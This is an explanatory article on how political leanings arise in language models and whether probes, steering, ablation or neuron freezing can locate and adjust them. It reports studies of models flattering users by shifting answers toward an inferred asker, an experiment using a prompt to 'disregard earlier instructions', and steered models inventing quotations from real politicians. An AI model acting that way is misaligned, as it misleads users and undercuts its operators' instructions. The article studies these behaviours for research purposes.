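# Why biases in fine-tuned language models are hard to find and adjust

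## How tuning gives a language model a political leaning

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Since 2023, researchers have given them political questionnaires, and the answers have mostly been left of centre. A developer who wants a different balance trains the model further or writes standing instructions for it, then tests its output, usually without knowing which parts of the network produce the slant. Researchers disagree about how much it matters that developers don't know this, and much of the disagreement is about what kind of thing a political leaning is.

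### From raw text to a chatbot

Developers start with pre-training. A program gives the network the start of a passage and compares the network's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) with the token that actually followed. The penalty, or loss, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to that token, so the loss is large when the network is confident in a wrong guess. For every weight in the network (weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how it computes), the program then works out whether a small increase or decrease would have lowered the loss, and adjusts the weight in that direction. After trillions of tokens, the developers have a base model, which can continue almost any text in roughly the same voice.

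A base model can write in both conservative and progressive voices. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave sentence openings to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with the conservative "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with the progressive "a right, not a privilege".

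Post-training follows pre-training and usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. People or other models write example answers, and developers train the network to predict them. The loss is the same as in pre-training, now summed over a whole answer $y$ to an instruction $x$. It is written $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability given by a model with weights $\theta$. Only the text is different, and there is far less of it. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) lists the data for OLMo 3, a model whose makers publish their training data. It had about 4 terabytes of main pre-training text, 3 gigabytes of fine-tuning examples and 0.8 gigabytes of rated answers.

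The rated answers come in pairs, one preferred and one rejected. In the older method developers first train a second network, a reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Write $\Delta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for how much likelier an answer has become since this stage began, with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model as it stood at the start. The loss for one pair is

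$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\beta$ a scale factor, and $\sigma$ a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. The formula has no term for politics. If both answers in a pair take the same side and differ in tone, what the network picks up is mostly tone.

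Meta trained Llama 3.1 with several rounds of fine-tuning and DPO. In Tam's comparison, the tuned version describes Medicare for All as a proposed healthcare reform and calls abortion access "a complex and sensitive topic", then gives arguments for each side.

A system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message, changes a model's output by adding to its input, and leaves the weights unchanged. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, by Fisher, Appel and colleagues, cites Anthropic's use of such prompts to keep its models off subjective political questions, and adds that they often handle implicit bias or coded language poorly. Deleting the prompt restores the old behaviour, but fine-tuning can't be undone this way.

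### Weights, activations and adapters

A model's weights are fixed once training ends, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, change with each text. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum to produce its activation. A layer consists of many neurons and a mechanism that carries information from earlier words to later ones, and its output feeds the next layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each of which outputs 4,096 unlabelled numbers for every token.

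Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and training a small correction, called an adapter, alongside some of them. For example, a weight matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces $W$ with $W+BA$, where $B$ has 4,096 rows and, say, 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only the 131,072 numbers in $A$ and $B$, less than 1% as many as in $W$. The 16 is the rank, and a low rank limits how many independent ways the correction can act.

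Fine-tuning with LoRA is enough to shift a model's politics. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) used it to push Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to the left or to the right, with training material that a larger model had built from Reddit and Truth Social posts. The adapter's product $BA$ is only a correction to the original weights $W$ and produces no answers without the rest of the network, so the leaning can't be attributed to the adapter alone.

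### A leaning is an average

To say that a model leans left, an examiner needs a set of questions $P$, a context $c$ in which to ask them (the system prompt, the wording, whatever the user has revealed), and a scoring rule $s$ that turns each answer into a number. The leaning is then

$$L=\operatorname*{mean}_{p\in P,\;\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c,\,p)} s(y),$$

the average score over questions $p$ and over the answers $y$ that the model gives in that context. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, use an average of this kind. For each topic they take 50 questions, draw five answers to each, have GPT-4o judge whether an answer supports, opposes or stays neutral, and average the judge's probabilities.

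Suppose an examiner gives a model three general statements, such as "Government should do more to reduce inequality", ten times each with no system prompt. The examiner scores a left-wing answer as −1, a neutral one as 0 and a right-wing one as +1, then changes one thing at a time.

| Set-up | Left | Neutral | Right | L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 19 | 10 | 1 | −0.6 |
| New P: three concrete proposals, such as a 60% top tax rate | 8 | 14 | 8 | 0 |
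| New c: a system prompt asks for both sides | 3 | 27 | 0 | −0.1 |
| New s: neutral answers dropped before averaging | 19 | – | 1 | −0.9 |

$L$ is $(-19+1)/30$ in the first row and $(-19+1)/20$ in the last, though both come from the same thirty answers. The model's weights are identical in all four rows, so −0.6 is not stored anywhere in them. The weights determine how the model would answer any question in any context, and $L$ summarises a small sample of those answers.

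Real models shift in the same way. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that models were left-wing on a Swiss questionnaire but centrist on actual referendum proposals. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models moved right when the asker was presented as a conservative Republican. The scoring rule matters more after tuning. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% in the base model to 22.1% in the tuned model for Google's Gemma, and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Alibaba's Qwen. A rule that discards neutral answers therefore discards about a fifth of the tuned Gemma's answers.

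Two models can also have similar values of $L$ but respond very differently to attempts to change their leaning, so an examiner who saw only $L$ could not tell them apart. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B in stages, on survey answers that mixed Democratic and Republican majority opinions in controlled proportions. Among the copies that ended up on the Democratic side after three stages, they compared those that the first stage had left neutral with those it had made Republican. A prompt telling the model to disregard earlier instructions and pick the Republican answer flipped 54% of the Democratic answers in the first group but only 6% in the second. Further fine-tuning on Republican answers had more effect on the second group, flipping 83% of its Democratic answers compared with 41% in the first.

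### Where the leaning comes from

In early studies, the political leaning seemed to come from post-training. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with American survey respondents on 1,498 questions, using a scale where 1 means that the answers have the same distribution. OpenAI's base model davinci matched liberals (0.774) and very conservative people (0.772) about equally well. The model text-davinci-003, which was tuned on human feedback, matched both groups less well, and the drop was larger for very conservative people (0.661) than for liberals (0.721). Generally liberal models still gave conservative answers on religion.

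Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and found most of them left of centre on nearly every test. Five base models scored near the middle, but this is weak evidence that tuning causes the leaning. 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, against 11% for the chat models, and their scores were hard to distinguish from random guessing. Rozado called the base-model results inconclusive and raised the possibility that pre-training creates a leaning that shows only after tuning has taught the model to answer coherently.

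Those models are long out of date, but that possibility has held up fairly well. Ceron and colleagues classified samples of the training text and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset. The ratio was 1.77 to 1 in OLMo 3's main pre-training mix and 6.28 to 1 in its fine-tuning examples, although a smaller share of the fine-tuning data was political. The OLMo 3 base model already leaned in the same direction as its tuned versions on the eight policy issues tested. Across all the models and datasets, the correlation between the data's stance and the model's stance averaged 0.88.

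That correlation is limited evidence, because each coefficient rests on only eight issues and the pre-training datasets are so similar (0.96 on average) that a model's stances would correlate with almost any of them. It doesn't show how much of the leaning a given dataset caused, and Ceron and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link. They could follow only one model, OLMo 3, through all the stages. Other studies are less consistent with these results. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) made models' replies more stable by putting human survey answers in the prompt, and found that instruction tuning can change the direction of bias relative to the base model. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), which looks at issues from US Supreme Court cases, reports no significant correlation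 between models' leanings and their post-training data.

Experiments that vary the tuning data give stronger evidence, at least about what post-training can do. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models on two popular datasets, neither designed to teach politics. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant examples were neutral. Alpaca is synthetic, and 67% of its relevant examples supported whatever was under discussion. When a small Llama model was tuned on WildChat, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, that probability rose by only 0.01, and the probability of a supportive answer increased instead.

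They report that preference training on two standard datasets then changed little because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same stance, which is the tone problem described above. "Little" understates the change, since support on climate change still rose by 0.20 with one method and 0.27 with another. When they built pairs that argued opposite sides, DPO moved the model, and the shift was largest where it already leaned the preferred way.

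So the content of the ratings may matter more than the training stage. A non-political case also suggests this. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traces a bias towards harmless options through the published stages of OLMo. In the chat version, the bias was flat until DPO and then jumped. The reasoning version also went through DPO but never acquired the bias. The chat version's DPO pairs ranked an assistant's conduct, while the reasoning version's pairs ranked the quality of reasoning.

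Pre-training also affects the ratings used in tuning, because the reward models that produce them are themselves language models with further training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt asking for "the greatest thing ever", the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". These are general values rather than party politics, but a political slant could be passed on in the same way.

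Post-training can also exaggerate the political leaning of its examples. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, when most of the training examples gave one party's answers, the model gave that party's answers even more often than the examples did, on questions the training had covered. This happened with all five sequences of training methods they tried, and with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

As I read the evidence, pre-training probably gives a model a rough political direction, and post-training greatly affects how strongly that direction shows, how often the model declines to take a side, and sometimes whether the direction persists. The claim about pre-training relies heavily on evidence from one model family.

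### What an examiner can inspect

An examiner can study a model's answers, its internals or its training records. A behavioural test needs only the answers, which are all that outsiders can get from most commercial models. The internals are the model's weights and activations. Researchers search these for patterns that track a trait, and sometimes alter the patterns while the model writes. The training records are the datasets, ratings and intermediate versions of the model. Ceron and colleagues could study these records only because some developers publish them.

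People who work on language models disagree about how a model produces a political leaning and whether they need to know this to adjust it. Some think the leaning corresponds to something identifiable in the activations, which researchers can find and strengthen or weaken. Others think many parts of the network together produce the leaning and much else, so adjusting it will tend to change other things too. A third group thinks developers can leave that question open, because adjusting a model and testing its answers works well enough without looking inside.

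## The case that a political leaning can be located and steered

A language model continues a speech by Bernie Sanders differently from a speech by Rand Paul, so its activations must differ somewhere between the input and the output. People who think a political leaning can be located claim, more boldly, that this difference is simple enough for a weighted sum of activations to detect and that later layers use it to produce the answer. If both claims are true, a developer could monitor a model's slant as it writes and increase or decrease it without retraining the model or relying on a prompt that users could try to override.

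Researchers might be able to read a political leaning from a model's activations, steer the politics of its output by changing those activations, or remove the leaning altogether. Reading it means telling Republican text from Democratic text using only the activations. The evidence is strong for reading, decent for steering, and weak for removal.

### Reading politics from activations

Let the list $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ be a model's activations for one token at one layer. A direction is a second list $w$ of the same length, scaled so that its squares add up to 1. The reading of $a$ along $w$ is

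$$a\cdot w=a_1w_1+a_2w_2+\dots+a_nw_n .$$

A probe is a simple classifier that learns a direction from labelled texts. For two parties, researchers usually fit $p=\sigma(v\cdot a+b)$, where $p$ is the probability that the text is Republican and $\sigma$ is the squashing function from the DPO loss. Training adjusts $v$ and $b$ until the correct party gets a high probability on most texts, and dividing $v$ by its length gives $w$. The language model doesn't change during this training. Another method takes less computation because it doesn't need a classifier. It uses the difference between the average activations over Republican texts and over Democratic texts.

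Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, probed three open models of about seven billion weights. They trained a separate probe on each attention head, a part of a layer that links each word to earlier ones. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 of these heads. The prompts asked for a statement by one of 552 American politicians, nearly all of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress. Each probe was trained to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from voting records and which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). For politicians not used in training, predictions from the best head in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the actual scores.

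When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15, which suggests that the probes could not fit just any scores, even with so many numbers available. Nonlinear probes (small neural networks in place of weighted sums) did no better overall, at 0.855 against 0.854 for Llama 2, so they argue that the property lies along a straight line. To check whether the models had memorised the published scores, they applied the same probes, unchanged, to prompts naming 400 news outlets, where a memorised list of politicians' voting scores would not help much. The predictions correlated with independent ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80.

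In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used what politicians write instead of how they vote. She ran 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress through the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and trained a probe at each layer to predict the author's party. She scored the probes by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen Democratic one. For example, if two Republican tweets have readings of 0.20 and 0.05 and two Democratic tweets have readings of 0.10 and −0.10, the Republican tweet has the higher reading in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

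In the first few layers the probes performed close to chance. The AUC passed 0.92 at layer 14 and stayed above that through the last layer. At layer 18, where Tam did the rest of her work, it was 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets held out of the probe's training. When she asked the model which party a tweet came from, it was right 64.4% of the time, and she concludes that the model encodes more about party than its answers show. The comparison is a little unfair, since the probe was trained on labelled tweets and the model got no examples. The high AUC could also partly reflect individual style, if tweets by the same member appear in both the training and the test data.

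The simple difference of averages did much worse at the same layer, with an AUC of 0.715. Tam takes this as a sign that partisanship has more than one dimension inside the model. That may be right, but one dimension could produce the same gap. Suppose party shifts only the first of two activations, and tweet length adds the same large random amount to both. The two parties' averages then differ only in the first activation, which mixes party with length. Subtracting the second activation from the first cancels length and leaves party, so the best probe points along $(1,-1)$ even though the averages differ along $(1,0)$. The gap does show that the probe and the difference of averages point in different directions, which matters for removal.

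A probe's reading can also differ from the leaning an examiner would measure in the model's text. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam took the direction she had learned from tweets and applied it to the tuned model's activations on 84 sentence openings, most of them about politics, history or science. The average reading was 0.169, further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet (0.080), yet the model's text was balanced. She traced the reading with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few components that people can often label. About two thirds of the reading was a constant that reflected the tweets on which she had trained the autoencoder. The probe also picks up format, since the largest remaining contribution came from a component that responds to numbered points, citations and formal phrasing, and the tweets that activated this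 component most were mostly Republican.

Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, make the related complaint that a single left–right axis can mix up different concepts, so they learn directions for several political dimensions instead. None of this undermines the basic result, which also holds for traits outside politics. For example, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) finds that probes can detect a model's tendency to agree with its user, and that only a small share of attention heads carry a strong signal.

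### Pushing the text left or right

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of the direction to its activations while it writes:

$$a'=a+\alpha w .$$

Because $w$ has length 1, the reading along $w$ changes by exactly $\alpha$. This would be equally true of a random direction of length 1, so the test of steering is whether the text changes.

Kim and colleagues partly succeeded in steering the political slant of models' text. They steered between 16 and 96 attention heads at once, at seven strengths from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and had the models write 1,134 short statements on nine issues. GPT-4o rated the slant of each statement, after its ratings of a sample had closely matched those of ten human raters. With at least 64 heads steered, the correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Steering worked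 most reliably on immigration and abortion. At strengths beyond those seven, the text became incoherent.

Their results also show that a leaning can be easy to read from layers where steering has little effect. Steering worked in the early and middle layers but had almost no effect from the middle to the last layers, even though some late heads were excellent for reading, including Vicuna's best one, in layer 24 of 32. Tam's AUC was also highest at the final layer, but she chose layer 18 because a change made at the end leaves no later computation to carry it into the text.

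*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant that uses probes only to select which attention heads to steer. The steering direction for each head comes from the difference between its average activations on liberal and conservative text. Steering needs a direction that later layers respond to, so a direction that classifies less well isn't necessarily worse for steering.

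In her own steering experiment, Tam used 150 openings on contested subjects and pushed the activations by 15% to 30% of their size. She prints completions for five of the openings. The last column of this summary shows the results when she removed the direction instead of pushing along it.

| Opening | Pushed left | Pushed right | Direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare for All would | cover everyone, "more equitable and effective" | be "a nightmare for taxpayers", according to a Republican congressman | be "a step back for patient care" |
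| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | raise pay for about 41 million workers | cost the average family about $1,200 a year | help low-paid workers but risk some jobs |
| Repealing Obamacare would | be "reckless", according to Harry Reid | raise costs for people with existing illnesses | cause a public health crisis |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | a "grave threat" to democracy, according to Barack Obama | "a power grab by Trump", though 13 justices would be constitutional | "a disaster for American democracy" |
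| Bernie Sanders represents | the party's progressive wing, a champion of workers | the radical left | Vermont in the Senate |

The first two rows are the best evidence that the direction affects what the model writes, because the same model takes opposite sides on the same opening when only the push changes. The push also changed answers to some questions that weren't explicitly political. Asked where in the United States to move, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when pushed right. Advice on cars and home energy showed no partisan change.

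The Obamacare and Supreme Court rows are weaker evidence for steering. Both pushes produced opposition to repealing Obamacare. On expanding the court, the leftward push produced an attack and the rightward push produced something close to a defence. Tam calls the effects systematic and predictable, but she does not say how many of the 150 went the expected way, and in *The Neutral Mask* she acknowledges that amplification sometimes reversed the expected direction.

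Many of the completions also included invented quotations. These were attributed to real politicians and experts, mostly from the side the steering favoured, but Tam could find no source for them. She considers this more consequential than the other two effects she describes, reversed stances and changes of style. It is hard to say how much of the invention comes from steering, because the Supreme Court completion with the direction removed also had a made-up newspaper byline, and she prints no completions from the untouched model for comparison.

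In a second experiment in *The Neutral Mask*, Tam pushed both the base model and the tuned one along single components from the autoencoder, such as one that responds to anti-Biden rhetoric. When pushed along that component, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model still described them neutrally. She concludes that tuning cuts the causal link between partisan activations and the text. That conclusion looks too strong, because she had earlier managed to steer the same tuned model. The results may differ because pushing along a single component has less force. On her scale, the strongest push along the full direction moved the partisan reading by 12, while the same push along the anti-Biden component moved it by only 1.46. Still, tuning seems to have made the model much harder to push.

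### Taking a direction out

If a direction carries the leaning, the obvious remedy is to delete it. This is ablation. For a unit vector $w$,

$$a'=a-(a\cdot w)\,w .$$

The reading along $w$ is then exactly zero. But the weights of later layers determine which combination of activations those layers use, and that combination may only partly overlap with $w$.

Suppose two activations are $a=(3,1)$ and a probe's direction is $w=(1,0)$, so the probe's reading is 3. Ablating that direction leaves $a'=(0,1)$, with a reading of 0. If later layers read along $(0.8,0.6)$, they get $0.8\times3+0.6\times1=3.0$ before ablation and $0.8\times0+0.6\times1=0.6$ afterwards, so a fifth of the leaning remains where the probe can't detect it.

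A stronger push can cancel the remainder in this example. Steering with $\alpha=-3.75$ gives $(-0.75,1)$, and the later reading is $-0.6+0.6=0$. But that setting works only for this text. For another text with $a=(3,5)$, the probe's reading before steering is again 3, but the later reading is 5.4, and canceling it takes $\alpha=-6.75$. Because the probe's reading is the same for both texts, the developer can't use it to choose between the two settings.

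Ablating the partisan direction had uneven results in Tam's experiment. The model described Bernie Sanders in plain biographical terms and gave a balanced account of the minimum wage, but it still produced a conservative line about patient care and doctors' autonomy on Medicare for All. Tam also found left-leaning framings on Obamacare and the Supreme Court, although the court completion she prints reads more like the conservative position. She says ablation weakens partisan content but does not guarantee neutrality, and she offers three explanations for the remaining slant.

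One explanation is that the model's left leaning comes from its training text or its human raters and is spread through the weights, so deleting a single direction could not remove it. This would account for the left-leaning content that remained, but not for the conservative line on Medicare.

Another possibility is that partisanship takes up several dimensions and the probe found only the dominant one. Her AUC figures lend this some support. If the difference between the average Republican and average Democratic activations lay entirely along $w$, reading along that difference or along $w$ would give the same AUC. The two AUCs were 0.715 and 0.945, so some of the difference lies off $w$ and remains after ablation. These figures don't show whether the later layers use it.

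Her remaining explanation is that later layers rebuild the partisan signal from other information. The word "Obamacare" is still in the prompt, and 14 layers follow layer 18. New probes trained on activations after the ablation would help to tell these explanations apart. Finding party at layer 18 would mean the original probe missed some of the signal, while finding it absent there but back by layer 25 would mean the network had rebuilt it.

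Zero may also not be the right target. Ablation is the same as steering with $\alpha=-(a\cdot w)$, so it moves every text to a reading of 0. On the 84 openings in *The Neutral Mask*, the tuned model wrote balanced text with readings around 0.169. If her 150 openings behave similarly, ablation pushed the text to the left, away from the readings at which this model writes neutrally.

A defender of the view can reply that removing one direction is too crude and that researchers should remove several. In the two-number example, removing both dimensions would work, but it would also erase anything else those numbers represented. Real networks use the same activations to represent many properties at once, which researchers call superposition, so each extra direction a developer removes raises the risk of damage.

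### Political neurons

Other research tries to locate political stance in individual neurons. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) investigated why fine-tuning a model to the right on race also moves it right on the economy. They suspected that some neurons handle political stance in general and others handle stance on a single topic.

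They worked with four models of three to eight billion weights and six topics: crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. For each topic they fine-tuned one copy of a model on left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning answers. They then ran the same text through both copies and compared every neuron. The score for neuron $i$ is

$$S_i=\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_{j=1}^{T}\big(a_i^{\text{right}}[j]-a_i^{\text{left}}[j]\big)^2},$$

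where $j$ runs over the $T$ tokens of the answers. A neuron with a high score behaves very differently in the two copies. For each topic they kept the neurons above a cut-off of 5%. Neurons on all six lists count as general, and the rest of each list counts as specific to its topic.

General neurons made up about 4.35% of the total and topic-specific ones about 0.65%. These add up to 5% because that was the cut-off, so they don't measure how much of a network deals with politics. The split is more informative, because about 87% of the neurons on a typical list appeared on all six, while six unrelated lists of that length would have almost nothing in common. The overlap could reflect political stance. It could also arise because the score doesn't adjust for a neuron's normal range, so neurons whose activations vary widely on any subject could make every list.

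The next experiment tested whether these neurons affect the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations of the chosen neurons in a right-tuned copy, then wrote those values into the same neurons of the original model while it answered, leaving the other neurons alone, a technique called patching. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer left (−1) or right (+1), with no neutral option. The original models leaned left on nearly every topic, with Llama 3.1 8B scoring −0.78 on both race and the economy. Patching the general neurons moved answers to the right on all the topics. Patching the neurons for one topic moved answers on that topic a lot and answers on the others only slightly.

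This is good evidence that a small set of neurons can carry a political shift from one model to another, but weaker evidence about where the leaning is. Most of these neurons were in the topmost layers, well above the layer that Tam steered, and Kim and colleagues found that steering attention heads in those topmost layers had almost no effect. The studies tested different components in different ways, and each found a different location.

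The last experiment comes closest to a practical tool. Zhang and colleagues again fine-tuned models to the right on one topic, but froze the output weights of the general neurons. They measured spillover as the root-mean-square change from the starting stance on the other five topics, on a scale from −1 to 1. They report that freezing the general neurons reduced spillover by 20% on average, while the stance on the target topic still shifted. Freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't help.

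The reported 20.6% reduction in spillover for Llama 3.1 8B appears to be the absolute drop in the average score, from 0.63 to 0.42. Relative to the starting point, spillover fell by about a third. By the same calculation, between 60% and 67% of the spillover remained in each of the four models. The effect of freezing also depended heavily on the topic. In Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the spillover from tuning on race by nearly half, but the spillover from tuning on science by only 8%.

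Some of the remaining spillover may be harmless. Topics overlap, and a model that changes its view of immigration should perhaps change some of its answers about race. Frozen neurons can also pass on a changed stance, because earlier layers keep training and change the neurons' inputs. But the remaining spillover also suggests that fine-tuning can spread a stance through other parts of the network, as does a check in which the researchers repeated the experiment with looser cut-offs, up to 25%, which freeze more neurons. In most cases, spillover was lowest at cut-offs of around 5% to 10% and then rose again. For Llama 3.1 8B tuned on crime, it was 0.43 at 5% and 0.70 at 25%.

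Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a less precise separation of general from topic-specific neurons. That can't be the whole explanation, because any neuron on all six lists at 5% is also on all six at 25%. So the general neurons from the original experiment were still frozen, and the stance spread anyway. It seems to have spread by another route, which would be odd if a general political stance were stored in those neurons.

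### Removal with an answer key

Political questions have no agreed correct answer, so nobody can say exactly what a model would write if its leaning were gone. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied biases on questions that do have correct answers in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C. A model that chose the right letter without the cue had resisted the cue if it chose the same letter with it, and had been swayed if it switched to the cued letter.

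They tested seven kinds of cue on models from five families, each with seven to nine billion weights. For each kind, they computed a direction by taking the difference between the average activations when the cue changed the answer and when it didn't. Projecting activations onto that direction separated the two groups on datasets that weren't used to compute it, with an average AUC of 0.69 to 0.82 depending on the model. Shifting activations along it changed the answers far more than shifting them along a random direction.

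For this trait, researchers could read the direction and push along it in every model family, but subtracting it corrected only a minority of the errors. At a strength that kept at least 90% of the resisted answers correct, subtraction recovered 7% of the changed answers in Llama and 20% in Qwen, with the other three families in between. A random direction recovered less than 5%. The requirement to protect correct answers explains part of the low figure for Llama, since a stronger push, chosen only to maximise recovery, recovered about 29%.

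The directions also varied between models and tasks. Four of the seven biases had closely aligned directions in Qwen but essentially unrelated ones in Llama, so results from one model are a poor guide to another. Gupta and colleagues took all their measurements at the moment when a model gives a single letter. In a pilot where the models reasoned before answering, the direction was much weaker and largely unrelated to the single-letter one, so deleting the single-letter direction would probably have little effect on the bias of a model that reasons first.

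## The case that a leaning is spread through the network

Attempts to remove a bias from a language model keep leaving some of it behind. Tam still found slanted text after she deleted the partisan direction, and more than half of the spillover remained when Zhang and colleagues froze the neurons they had identified as political. People who think a leaning is spread through the network would have predicted this, because in their view the weights that produce a model's politics also produce everything else.

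Proponents of this view argue that training adjusts the same weights whether the text is a senator's speech or a recipe, and that the loss has no term that rewards keeping the two separate. A weight that helps the model with the speech may therefore also help it with the recipe. If so, a developer who changes that weight to alter the model's politics will also change how it handles recipes.

Each output also depends on many weights. A single sentence about the minimum wage draws on vocabulary, economics, tone and a guess about the reader, and weights in every layer contribute to all of these. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that transformers (the type of network behind today's chatbots) usually have more weights than they need and can represent the same information in many components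 at once. Disabling one component may therefore change very little.

Models with different weights can even give exactly the same answers. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by 2 and replaces any negative result with 0, and the next layer multiplies the neuron's output by 3. An input of 1 gives 6. Changing the two weights to 6 and 1 would leave the output the same for this and every other input. So two models can give the same answers to every question, political or not, with quite different weights. A list of "political weights" from one would be little help in editing the other.

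Most researchers would accept this as a description of neural networks in general, but they disagree about degree. A weight can contribute to many behaviours and still matter far more to one of them, in which case a developer could edit it with tolerable damage to the others. Researchers can't tell from the general argument how often that happens.

### Three properties in two dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, activations mix properties together because a network represents properties as overlapping directions, which lets it represent more properties than a layer has activations.

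Suppose a layer has only two activations but has to represent three properties: conservative slant, formal tone and legal subject matter. The network can space their directions evenly around a circle, at $(1,0)$, $(-0.5,0.87)$ and $(-0.5,-0.87)$. The dot product of any two is about −0.5, so a text with one property also produces a reading of about −0.5 for each of the others. Later layers can remove these unwanted readings by treating negative values as zero, as many neurons do. The scheme works well as long as most texts have only one of the properties.

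The table shows how steering or ablating along the slant direction affects a formal text with no slant and no legal content.

| | Activations | Conservative slant | Formal tone | Legal subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Pushed right by 2 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Pushed left by 2 | (−2.5, 0.87) | −2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Slant direction ablated | (0, 0.87) | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

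Pushing to the right removes all the formality, while pushing to the left doubles it and makes the text read as slightly legal. Ablation reduces the formality by a quarter, even though the text had no slant to remove.

A two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by about 1/64, so a push of 2 would move an unrelated property by around 0.03. Related properties are a larger risk because their directions may overlap much more. For instance, Tam's partisan direction also picked up citations and formal phrasing.

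Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Researchers often find neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, as the hypothesis predicts, but Barez and colleagues cite a result by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) that such neurons can appear even when there are enough neurons for every concept to have its own. Superposition would also only partly support the view that a leaning is spread through the network, because overlap makes side effects likely but doesn't show that the leaning has no location. In the example, slant does have a direction, and someone who knew all three directions could, at least for some texts, work out a push whose effect on the later layers was to change slant alone.

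### Where a model stores a fact and where an edit works

The best-known success in locating something inside a language model involved facts, not attitudes. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a way to find which activations carry a fact, and ROME, a method for rewriting the fact by editing weights. They used the tracing results to help choose which layer to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had mainly set out to test whether one should edit a fact where the model stores it, though this seems obvious.

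Causal tracing compares several runs of the same prompt. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher saves the activations from this run, then adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" at the input, and the probability drops to 0.001. In further runs the researcher keeps the noise but restores the saved activations $a_{t,\ell}$ at one token $t$ and one layer $\ell$, and lets the later layers continue from there:

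$$\text{tracing effect}=p(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise},\ a_{t,\ell}\ \text{restored})-p(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise}).$$

If restoring a layer brings the probability back up to 0.462, that layer has recovered half of what the noise destroyed. (In practice Hase and colleagues restored five neighbouring layers at a time, and only the output of the neurons.)

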